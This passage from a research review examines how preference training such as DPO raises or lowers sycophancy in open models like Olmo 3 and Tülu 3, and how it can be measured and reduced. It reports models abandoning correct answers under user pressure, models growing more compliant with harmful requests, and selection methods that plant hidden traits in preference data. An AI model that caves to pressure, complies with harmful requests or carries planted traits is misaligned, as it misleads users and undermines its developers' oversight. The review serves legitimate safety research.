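| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
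| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9) | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3-32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |

In the second row, neither teacher gives in more than 5.3% of the time, yet the student trained on their replies gives in 36.5% of the time. In the third row, the chosen teacher gives in 46.4% of the time and the student only 17.9%. The student's sycophancy depends less on how sycophantic the chosen teacher is than on how that teacher compares with the rejected one. Similarly, in the experiment on section headings, DPO pushed the model far beyond anything in its data.

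However, the correlation depends heavily on one teacher. Qwen3-0.6B almost never gives in, so the pairs that include it have all the extreme log-ratios. Leaving those pairs out and recalculating from the published rates lowers R² to about 0.2. Moderate log-ratios therefore predict the result only weakly, although very large ones predict it clearly.

The teachers' sizes could explain some of what the ratio doesn't. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the effects of size and sycophancy are hard to separate. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B have nearly equal sycophancy rates, yet preferring the larger model's replies doubled the student's rate and preferring the smaller model's halved it. The OLMo 2 pairs are evidence against the size explanation, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and preferring its replies raised the student's rate.

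It is also unclear what Qwen3-0.6B does well. When the user names a wrong option, it gives in 59.1% of the time, slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Its low rate of giving in to vaguer objections may mean that it tends to repeat itself, rather than that it stands by a correct answer. If so, the student may have learned from the contrast to respond more to the user's latest message, which is usually good.

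### Swapping the labels

The most direct evidence that the contrast causes the change comes from two runs that used the same prompts and replies but swapped the chosen and rejected labels. The student gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's replies were the chosen ones and 0.6% of the time when they were the rejected ones. The lower rate is about 12 percentage points below the rate before DPO.

Swapping the labels isn't a usable remedy, because it trains the model to prefer the weaker teacher in every respect. The student's accuracy on the full MMLU test was 39.3% with swapped labels, down from 57.7% with the original ones. Some of that drop comes from long answers that hit the 16-token limit before naming an option. The limit doesn't undermine the sycophancy result, since nearly all the second answers in that test contained a readable letter.

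### Chosen replies alone, other losses and another model

SFT on the chosen replies from the full preference data also raised the sycophancy rate, from 12.5% to 21.3%, a little under half the increase from DPO. The rejected replies seem to account for the rest, although the SFT run used a learning rate five times as high, so the comparison isn't exact.

Blank and colleagues then tried six other contrastive objectives, meaning losses that raise the probability of good replies and lower that of bad ones. All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

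| Training on Olmo 3's preference data | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on chosen replies | 21.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 |
| APO-zero | 32.4 |
| KTO | 33.6 |
| SimPO | 39.2 |
| IPO | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 44.1 |
| APO-down | 44.5 |

The figure for APO-down is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers contained no readable letter. The share was 27% for IPO. The other results show that the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula. The increase occurred even with APO-zero, which limits the gain from making rejected replies less likely.

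Preference training doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic. The sycophancy rate of Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during its DPO stage. Its developers had used a GPT judge to choose between replies from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the replies with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and trained the SFT version again, the rate rose to 27.0%. Olmo 3's preference data raised it to 28.6%. The increase therefore appears on two base models and with two sets of prompts.

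All the student models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a separate stage-by-stage study of released models points in the opposite direction.

### Looking for the pairs responsible

Blank and colleagues searched Olmo 3's preference data for pairs that reward the model for giving in to the user, which would be an obvious explanation for the sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn, and the search found 11 out of about 260,000 in which the user corrects the model on a matter of fact. In those 11, the user usually asks the model to add or update something it had missed. Both replies comply, and the chosen one is simply better.

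Another possibility is that the labels favour agreement in general, even in single-turn conversations. To test this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each reply endorsed the user's stated or implied view, without telling it which reply was chosen. It found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones. In pairs where only one reply endorsed the user's view, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time when the view was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true. Taken at face value, the labels favour correcting a mistaken user.

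They also tried to trace the sycophancy to particular training pairs using the model's activations. They measured how DPO had changed the activations on the test conversations. For every training pair, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected reply from those for the chosen one and compared the difference with that change. The pairs whose difference matched the change best should be the ones responsible. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 made no difference to the sycophancy.

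Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs suggests why. The sycophancy rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 31.1% with 75,000, which is about the same as in the released DPO model. Even if all 60,000 pairs removed by filtering had come from the delta-learning part, about 65,000 would have remained, nearly enough to reproduce the effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could discard over 70% of the full dataset without reducing sycophancy. That would be true if the remaining pairs all came from the delta-learning part, but not if they were a random 30% of the full dataset.

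Another side effect of these data is less diffuse. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo 3, describes work by the interpretability company Goodfire on how preference training made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of that change to individual pairs whose chosen reply complied and whose rejected reply discouraged compliance. Filtering pairs is worth trying when a fault appears in their text.

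### How many weak signals can add up

DPO's optimum describes how the student should reply to prompts like those in the data, and the data contain almost no objections. The log-ratio argument therefore doesn't explain how the difference between the teachers generalises to a situation that neither faced while writing the replies.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general mechanism. Their method, logit-linear selection, picks pairs from an ordinary preference dataset so that DPO on those pairs makes a model act as if it had a certain instruction, even when no pair mentions it. If a is the instruction, such as "always reply in Spanish", the score of a pair is

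$$w=\big[\log p(y_w\mid x,a)-\log p(y_w\mid x)\big]-\big[\log p(y_l\mid x,a)-\log p(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here p is the probability that a selector model assigns to a reply, with or without the instruction. The score has the same form as DPO's margin with beta set to 1, where the policy is the selector with the instruction and the reference is the selector without it. A high score therefore means that following the instruction would widen the margin on that pair. A student trained on many such pairs can lower its loss by behaving as if it had received the instruction.

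The theory assumes that a model's log-probabilities are roughly linear, in the sense that

$$\log p(y\mid x,a)\approx\varphi(a)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

where φ turns an instruction into a list of about 10,000 numbers and ψ does the same for a prompt and reply. Writing ∅ for no instruction, the score becomes

$$w\approx\big(\varphi(a)-\varphi(\varnothing)\big)\cdot\big(\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The rule from the worked example with two shared features also applies on a much larger scale. The two responses in almost every pair differ slightly in the direction of almost every instruction, for reasons unrelated to the pair's topic. These differences are too small to notice in a single pair, but they add up if they mostly point the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair pushes the model by 0.01 on average in some direction, with random variation of size 1. Over 100 pairs, the total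 push is 1, much smaller than the random variation of about 10. Over 75,000 pairs, the total push is 750 and the random variation is only about 274.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, by one of the paper's authors (Shetty, 2026), states the formal result. If the selector is close to the student's reference model and the linear approximation holds, a student that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs has margins that correlate with those of the instructed model. The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset. OLMo 2 7B scored the pairs, and the researchers removed any directly related to the instruction and kept the top tenth of the rest. When the instructed trait was a liking for elephants, they removed every pair that mentioned elephants. A student trained on the selected pairs still mentioned an elephant in its advice on household budgets.

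The selected pairs also changed students other than the selector. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that this would follow if different models represent prompts and replies in similar ways. They add that such data probably strengthen tendencies a model already has rather than teach it anything new. This fits Olmo 3's SFT model, which already gave in to many objections.

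Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used the method to train sycophancy into student models. A one-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs, using the instruction to be extremely sycophantic and always agree with the user. Training on these pairs made the students more sycophantic than training on a random selection did.

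Sycophancy in that experiment may not be the same behaviour as abandoning a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues gave Olmo 3's SFT model the same instruction, its rate of giving in rose by only 0.8 percentage points. An instruction to yield to social pressure when someone disputes an answer raised it by 16 points, so they used the second instruction when they applied logit-linear selection to Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. Students trained on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs were less than 3 points more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, and there was no difference under Olmo 3's own training settings. The method did work on Tulu 2.5.

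Blank and colleagues attribute the failure to how delta learning builds its data. The pairs in Tulu 2.5 come from many sources and favour different behaviours, so a selector can pick out those that favour sycophancy. In the delta-learning data, the same two teachers wrote every pair, and all the pairs carry about the same amount of the signal. The result fits the theory but isn't a test of it. The instruction may also have poorly described how Qwen3-32B differs from Qwen3-0.6B, in which case selecting pairs with it would fail too.

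Hu and colleagues audit a dataset without first guessing the instruction. They keep the model's weights fixed, search for a system prompt that lowers the DPO loss, and have the model put that prompt into words. For almost all students, at least one of three attempts on the data with a planted trait produced a prompt from which another model could identify the trait. Random preference data nearly always produced generic prompts. The researchers haven't yet applied the method to data like Olmo 3's, in which nobody planted a trait.

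### Choosing different teachers

Blank and colleagues recommend that the chosen and rejected replies come from models with similar sycophancy rates. Their results only partly support this, because preferring Qwen3-14B's replies to Qwen3-4B's doubled the student's sycophancy rate even though the two models have similar rates. A stronger teacher that is also clearly less sycophantic than the weaker one looks safer. When OLMo-2-32B wrote the chosen replies and OLMo-2-7B wrote the rejected ones, the student gave in 11.9% of the time, about as often as before DPO, and its MMLU accuracy was as good as with the original Qwen pair. That result comes from a single run, and a developer using this approach would have to measure every behaviour of concern in both teachers beforehand.

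A more practical way to follow the same advice is to draw replies from many models and have a judge choose between them, so that no single teacher's habits fill one side of the data. This worked for Tülu 3, but Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to prefer replies from larger models, which are often more sycophantic, and that this would leave a weaker form of the contrast in the data.

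### Penalising what the margin relies on

A developer can also change what the model learns from the data without changing the data. In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the DPO loss that discourages the model from widening the margin between chosen and rejected responses by becoming more sycophantic.

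The penalty needs a direction in the model's activations that stands for giving in. To find it, Fel and colleagues collected 4,706 two-turn conversations in which the SFT model had first answered an MMLU question correctly. It went on to give in to an objection in 2,217 of them and held firm in 2,489. The direction, v, is the difference between the average activations in the two groups, scaled to length 1. If h is the activation at a layer about halfway through the model and m is the preference margin, the reliance of the margin on this direction is

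$$\nu=(\nabla_h m\cdot v)\,(h\cdot v)$$

The second factor measures how far the activation points along v, and the first how much the margin would change if it moved further that way. Their product estimates how much of the margin comes from the sycophancy direction. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\nu^2]$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model may still represent whether it is giving in, but it gains little by using that information to tell chosen replies from rejected ones. Because training can move the representation to a new direction that the penalty doesn't cover, one detailed run recalculated v every ten steps.

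With this penalty, Olmo 3 7B kept nearly all the benchmark gains from DPO, while its sycophancy stayed close to the SFT level. Lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy, but lost some of the gains. Filtering the data, adjusting the reward of individual pairs, and inoculation prompting (asking for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it as a default) did no better than lowering the learning rate. Fel and colleagues suspect that these three methods need examples of the behaviour to work on. In their search of the data, a judge model labelled less than 1% of the replies sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 pairs did reduce sycophancy when they used a better direction than Blank and colleagues had, but only slightly.

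Two variants of the penalty, which measure reliance by adding noise along v or by swapping in values from other examples, didn't work here. The successful version also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The benefit is less certain for the 32B model because DPO had raised its sycophancy less.

Penalising an internal signal could make the signal harder to detect without changing the behaviour. Fel and colleagues checked for this by testing whether the direction still distinguished replies that give in from those that hold firm. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original direction's score fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, while a newly fitted linear detector still scored 1. They also copied five consecutive layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. This produced about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and changed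 the average benchmark score by no more than 0.6 points, so most of the difference lies in a small part of the network.

The direction came from the same kind of conversation as the test, in which a correct answer to an MMLU question is followed by a short objection. The test questions were new, but the penalty may still be specific to that format. Neither Blank and colleagues nor Fel and colleagues tested flattery, disputes over open-ended advice, or a counsellor who drops the client's goal.

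## What released models show before and after preference training

Ai2 and a few other open projects publish model checkpoints from after each stage of training. Running the same tests on a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints measures the net effect of the preference stage on a real model trained with full-sized datasets.

Comparing a model's checkpoints before and after preference training can't isolate the effect of the rejected replies, because developers also change the prompts, chosen replies, loss and learning rate between the two. For example, SFT on the chosen replies alone reproduces part of Olmo 3's increase in sycophancy, but a before-and-after comparison shows only the total increase after DPO. Developers also usually release only one preference-trained version, so there is no version trained with different rejected replies to compare it with.

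### Nine comparisons across three model families

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested the released checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B (a small open model from Hugging Face), Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. SmolLM3's preference stage uses APO, and the other two use DPO. On all three benchmarks they ran, a higher score means more sycophancy.

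- SycEval disputes a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
- A set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues has users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of replies that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice. A judge model checks whether a reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

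| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final | Change at preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
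| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Every SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. The largest increase after SFT came during reinforcement learning, which used no preference pairs and raised Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

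The 92% figure is less striking than it sounds because no score can exceed 100%, so a model that scores 84% after SFT has already reached at least 84% of any later score. The figure also compares scores measured from zero rather than from neutral. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above it after DPO, so SFT had produced about 83% of that lean.

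Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Olmo 3's rate on SycEval rose from 46.9% to 53.5% for mathematics and fell from 86.7% to 82.2% for medicine. On ELEPHANT, the biggest changes came in replies to forum posters whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. DPO made Olmo 3 validate these posters more often (87.6% of replies, up from 74.0%) and avoid direct guidance more often (83.9%, up from 65.8%), but accept their framing less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%).

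The ELEPHANT score in the table averages four rates and includes only the first of those three. Averaging all seven published rates would turn Tülu 3's small fall into a rise of 1.5 points, and preference training would have raised sycophancy in five of the nine comparisons instead of four. The count therefore depends on which rates are averaged, although the changes are small on average either way.

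### How sycophantic are the training data?

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. For each of 450 opinion questions, they subtracted a model's activations for the answer that disagrees with the user from those for the answer that agrees, then averaged the differences to get a direction in activation space. They then scored samples from each training dataset by how far the activations for the sample's text pointed in that direction.

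SFT replies and chosen preference replies scored about the same for sycophancy on average, and neither type was consistently higher. But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, Olmo 3 on 17 times as many and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

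Exposure is a reasonable measure for SFT, which imitates its examples, but a poor one for DPO, where the difference between chosen and rejected replies matters more than the average of either. Yang and colleagues found that the chosen replies scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The average SFT reply scored 0.014 to 0.052 above the average for all the training data. The preference data therefore also favour this direction, even though they contain far fewer examples.

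The direction may not represent sycophancy well. The highest-scoring SFT datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are maths problems about named people, such as a farmer weighing cattle, which have little to do with pleasing the user. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain cheerful words and personal names. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activations at the layer they used for scoring data raised its judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points out of 100, though doing the same to SmolLM3 raised its score by 26.5. The difference between chosen and rejected replies doesn't predict every benchmark result either, since Tülu 3 became more sycophantic on opinions and less so on SycEval.

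### Why one test doubled and another barely moved

Olmo 3's SycEval score rose by 3.3 points during DPO, while the rate that Blank and colleagues measured at the same stage more than doubled. Both studies tested the same released checkpoints, so the difference must come from the tests.

The form of the objection probably explains most of the difference between SycEval's results and those of Blank and colleagues. Every SycEval challenge names a wrong answer, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, an explanation or an invented journal article. Blank and colleagues used vaguer objections in their main test, and got very different results with a separate set that names a wrong option.

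| Checkpoint | Gives in, no answer named (%) | Gives in, wrong answer named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3, DPO (released) | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3, DPO on Qwen3 replies | 27.0 | 59.7 |

The most surprising result is in the last row. Retraining Tülu 3 on replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B more than doubled how often it gave in to vague objections, but reduced how often it gave in to objections that name an answer. A researcher who tested only the second kind of objection would conclude that the retraining made the model less sycophantic.

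A high starting score limits how much of an increase a test can detect. Applying Yang and colleagues' measure to this table gives Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint 40% of the later sycophancy in the first column and 101% in the second. Olmo 3's SycEval scores fit this pattern, rising from 47% on mathematics and falling from 87% on medicine.

The timing of the challenge also differs. SycEval puts half of its challenges before the question, in a new conversation, so the context doesn't include the model's earlier answer. Accepting the user's claim in those cases is closer to repeating a false statement than to sycophantic agreement.

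The questions and the scoring also differ. Blank and colleagues' test uses one fixed set of easy questions and allows only a one-letter reply. Yang and colleagues let the model write up to 756 tokens, and a judge model decided whether the new answer was right. With that much room, a model can rework a mathematical problem and find that its first answer was correct. SycEval also counts only the questions that a checkpoint first answered correctly, so the set of questions changes between checkpoints. If DPO helps a model answer some harder questions, but the model changes those answers more readily, its score could rise even if its behaviour on the easier questions stays the same.

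The two studies agree on the released Tülu 3, which became less likely to abandon correct answers during DPO in both.

### Main origin and possible cause

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once two claims are separated. The first is that preference training is the main origin of sycophancy in language models. Yang and colleagues' results for three small open models are evidence against this, as are Blank and colleagues' own figures for objections that name an answer. But preference training may still play an indirect role. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data was generated by larger models that had already been through preference training.

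The other claim is that certain preference pairs can sharply raise a particular kind of sycophancy. The evidence comes from training runs that changed the teacher models or swapped the labels. Yang and colleagues' comparison can't refute this claim because each model family has only one preference dataset, so the comparison doesn't show what a different dataset would have done.

SmolLM3 comes closest to a counterexample. The names of its published preference datasets indicate that one part uses Tülu 3's prompts with replies from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same models whose replies raised sycophancy in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Yet SmolLM3's sycophancy didn't rise on any of the three benchmarks. However, that part of the data trains the model's reasoning mode, and Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off for their tests. Their SycEval challenges also name an answer, so Yang and colleagues could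 have missed the effect that Blank and colleagues found.

### When the rejected reply is a refusal

Researchers can learn more from released checkpoints when the training data is also public, because they can change the data and repeat the preference stage. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri, did this with OLMo 2 7B. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but after DPO it complied with many of them. Both versions refused when the requests had no such instruction. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

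To find the pairs responsible, the researchers used the activation method that Blank and colleagues later tried on Olmo 3. Let a(x, y) be the SFT model's average activation over a reply y to a prompt x. The method compares two vectors:

$$b=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big],\qquad d=a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)$$

The vector b describes the average change in the model's behaviour across 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered. The vector d describes the behaviour favoured in one training pair. Each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between b and d, so the score is highest when the two vectors point the same way.

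In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen reply complied with an objectionable request and the rejected reply refused it. The researchers then tried three changes to the dataset of about 378,000 pairs, retraining from the SFT checkpoint each time. They tested the new models on 120 requests taken from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
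| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't hurt the model's mathematics or instruction-following, or make it refuse harmless requests more often. Swapping the labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. Ranking pairs by these activations worked better overall than a gradient-based method or a judge model's toxicity ratings, although both alternatives did better when only a few pairs were removed.

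These retraining runs are much stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of released checkpoints, but they don't isolate the effect of the rejected responses. Removing a pair takes away a compliant chosen reply as well as a rejected refusal, and swapping the labels reverses the training signal on both. A cleaner test would keep the compliant chosen replies and replace each rejected refusal with a poor reply that also complies.

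Goodfire describes many of the top pairs as mislabelled. Some of the requests were for crude or mocking fiction, though, and in some of those cases a judge could reasonably prefer a helpful reply to an over-cautious refusal. The dataset also contained plenty of good examples of a refusal chosen over a compliant reply, but the model still became more compliant, so a developer who checked only for such examples would have missed the problem.

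Removing about 8% of OLMo 2's pairs eliminated most of the behaviour, whereas the same method failed on Olmo 3's sycophancy even after Blank and colleagues had removed about 23% of the pairs. The OLMo 2 result also qualifies their advice to draw replies from a large pool of models, because its data came from 20 models and a few of them still had a disproportionate effect.

### A warmth-related failure that DPO reduced

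The preference stage of OLMo 2 7B also had a welcome effect. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) study goal displacement, in which a model offers warmth and reassurance instead of the help the user asked for. For example, someone who has just lost a job might ask what to do first and get several paragraphs of comfort, with nothing about unemployment benefits or health insurance.

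The benchmark has 230 scenarios, which differ in whether the user is distressed and whether some fact rules out the obvious answer. To score a reply, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge what is left. If the remainder is noticeably thin or almost empty, the reply counts as displaced. A warm reply can pass if it also contains the practical help.

In the 65 scenarios that combine distress with such a constraint, the base model and the SFT model each displaced the goal in 34 (52.3%). After DPO, the model did so in 9 (13.8%). The drop is too large to be chance, but two judge models scored these checkpoints, and judge models agreed only moderately with independent human raters on displacement (weighted kappa 0.49).

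Ariel and Laban don't claim to know what in the preference data caused the drop. One plausible explanation is that general preference data usually favour the more complete of two replies, so a reply that offers only comfort tends to be the rejected one. If so, OLMo 2's developers trained against this failure unintentionally.

Goal displacement resembles capitulation, since the model gives up the person's goal to comfort them, but here the user wants the help and isn't resisting it. The benchmark also covers the opposite failure, which Ariel and Laban call reverse displacement. The user only wants to be heard, but the model starts solving problems. This is milder than confrontation but has a similar cause, since the model puts a practical goal ahead of the person. Displacement and reverse displacement can occur separately. DeepSeek-V3 never displaced the goal in the constrained scenarios but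 gave unwanted solutions in 22.9% of the scenarios that called only for empathy. In OLMo 2, most of the fall in reverse displacement came during SFT, not DPO.

Goal displacement is also different from sycophancy. In a separate test of 80 replies, human raters found 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, including 3 that were both. A drop in one is therefore little evidence of a change in the other. In OLMo 2, the preference stage made the model more useful to distressed people but also more willing to answer some harmful requests, so a developer can't describe a preference stage as simply making a model better or worse behaved.

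### Failures that appear after the first reply

Ariel and Laban score only the first reply, as ELEPHANT does, and SycEval scores one answer to each challenge. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested what happens when the user keeps applying pressure. In each of their 500 scenarios, a language model plays a user who has a plan for pressuring the assistant and adapts it to the assistant's replies over five exchanges. A judge then reads the whole conversation. The researchers tested eight finished models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios.

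A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited, and 99% of the most severe ones. These percentages are high partly because of the test's design. If failures were spread evenly over five replies, 80% would come after the first. The simulated users also often add pressure as the conversation continues, and the most common failure, dropping a supported position because the user insists, can't happen until the model has taken a position.

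Since Pulipaka and colleagues tested only finished models, their results don't show which training stage causes these failures. But they do suggest that the checkpoint comparisons could miss differences that appear later in a conversation. Two checkpoints could respond equally well to a first message and differ by the fourth, after the user has asked for the same thing three times.

They also object that ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, so a model can score worse for acknowledging someone's distress appropriately. This matters for the claim that sycophancy begins during SFT. Among coherent replies to ELEPHANT's advice questions, Olmo 3's rate of validation rose from 47.1% in the base model to 84.1% after SFT. Some of that rise may simply come from a text predictor learning to reply politely, as an assistant would.

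FIGS avoids this by scoring sycophancy on one scale and, on a second, whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and respects the user's choices. When the researchers added a system prompt telling models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight models, but failures on the second scale rose in all eight, significantly in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash's replies became more accurate but much colder, with sycophancy falling from 64.4% to 7.4% and failures on the second scale rising from 5.5% to 41.8%.

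A third prompt asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. With it, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, and none of the four models tested failed more than 2 of the 110 scenarios on the second scale. The researchers tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But Chen and colleagues got a similar result in counselling by adding an instruction that also named both aims.

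## Training against one failure and testing for others

Telling models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic in Pulipaka and colleagues' test, but also colder. Training against sycophancy can similarly overshoot, and a developer who measures only sycophancy afterwards won't notice. Researchers were using DPO against sycophancy by 2024, when Khan, Alam and colleagues published *Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Language Models via Direct Preference Optimization*. Several later studies train on one target and also measure other behaviours.

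### Less validation, but sometimes no verdict

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the advice benchmark that Yang and colleagues ran on released checkpoints. It also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct against three of the behaviours the benchmark measures: validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

Each preference pair contains one reply that validates the user and one that doesn't. The validating reply was chosen if a person answering the same question had also validated the user, and rejected otherwise. The data could therefore teach the model when to validate, not only to validate less.

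The first three columns of results show how many percentage points the model's rate was above the human rate on open-ended advice questions. The last column shows the share of 1,591 personal conflicts, each described once from each side, in which the model told both parties they were not in the wrong.

| DPO against | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Both sides cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
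| Nothing (untrained) | +59 | +73 | +30 | 68 |
| Validation | −12 | +36 | +27 | 10, mostly no verdict |
| Indirectness | +6 | −4 | +18 | 75 |
| Framing | +53 | +67 | +32 | 0, mostly no verdict |
| All three | +38 | +11 | +19 | 0, mostly no verdict |

People validated the user in 22% of their replies to these questions, and the untrained model did so in about 81%. Training against validation lowered the model's rate to roughly 10%, below the human rate, even though some of the training pairs may have favoured validation. Training against framing did not reduce framing.

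Some side effects were welcome. Training against indirectness nearly eliminated the excess validation, and training against validation halved the excess indirectness. The correlation between these two behaviours across the untrained models' replies was only 0.19, so a developer who checked it would have had little reason to expect that training against one would change the other so much.

The zeros in the last column come from models that mostly stopped giving the verdict they had been asked for. The benchmark counts a failure only when the model explicitly clears both sides, so a model can improve its score by not answering. The model trained against indirectness did give verdicts, and it cleared both sides slightly more often than before training. In a separate experiment that allowed only yes-or-no answers, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train models towards particular values. The best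 of these, trained to value responsibility, cleared both sides in 23% of cases.

### A test that stubbornness can pass

Blank and colleagues' two-turn test always begins with a correct answer, so a model that never changes its mind gets the same perfect score as one that considers each objection and finds it mistaken. To tell them apart, a test also needs cases in which the model is wrong and the user is right. Those cases aren't enough on their own, because a model that gives in to everyone would pass them all.

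Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, ran both kinds of test. The second tested for over-correction, in which a model trained against sycophancy fails to accept a valid correction. They collected 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, had the user suggest the correct answer and add "I am not sure", and counted how often the model accepted it.

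The table compares this with accuracy on questions that contain a false claim by the user. Without mitigation, that accuracy was 8.1% for Mistral-7B and 11.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Mistral, accurate despite a false claim (%) | Mistral, accepts a valid correction (%) | Qwen2.5, accurate despite a false claim (%) | Qwen2.5, accepts a valid correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3 | 60.9 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
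| SFT on examples of disagreement | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 42.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

SFT on examples of disagreement made Mistral more accurate when the user was wrong, but the model then accepted barely a quarter of valid corrections. A developer who ran only the first test would have seen this as progress. With a step-by-step prompt, the model accepted valid corrections at a high rate but showed almost no resistance to false claims. Beigi and colleagues explain that step-by-step reasoning tends to rationalise whatever the user has said. They don't report how often the unprompted models accepted corrections, so the step-by-step prompt is the closest available baseline.

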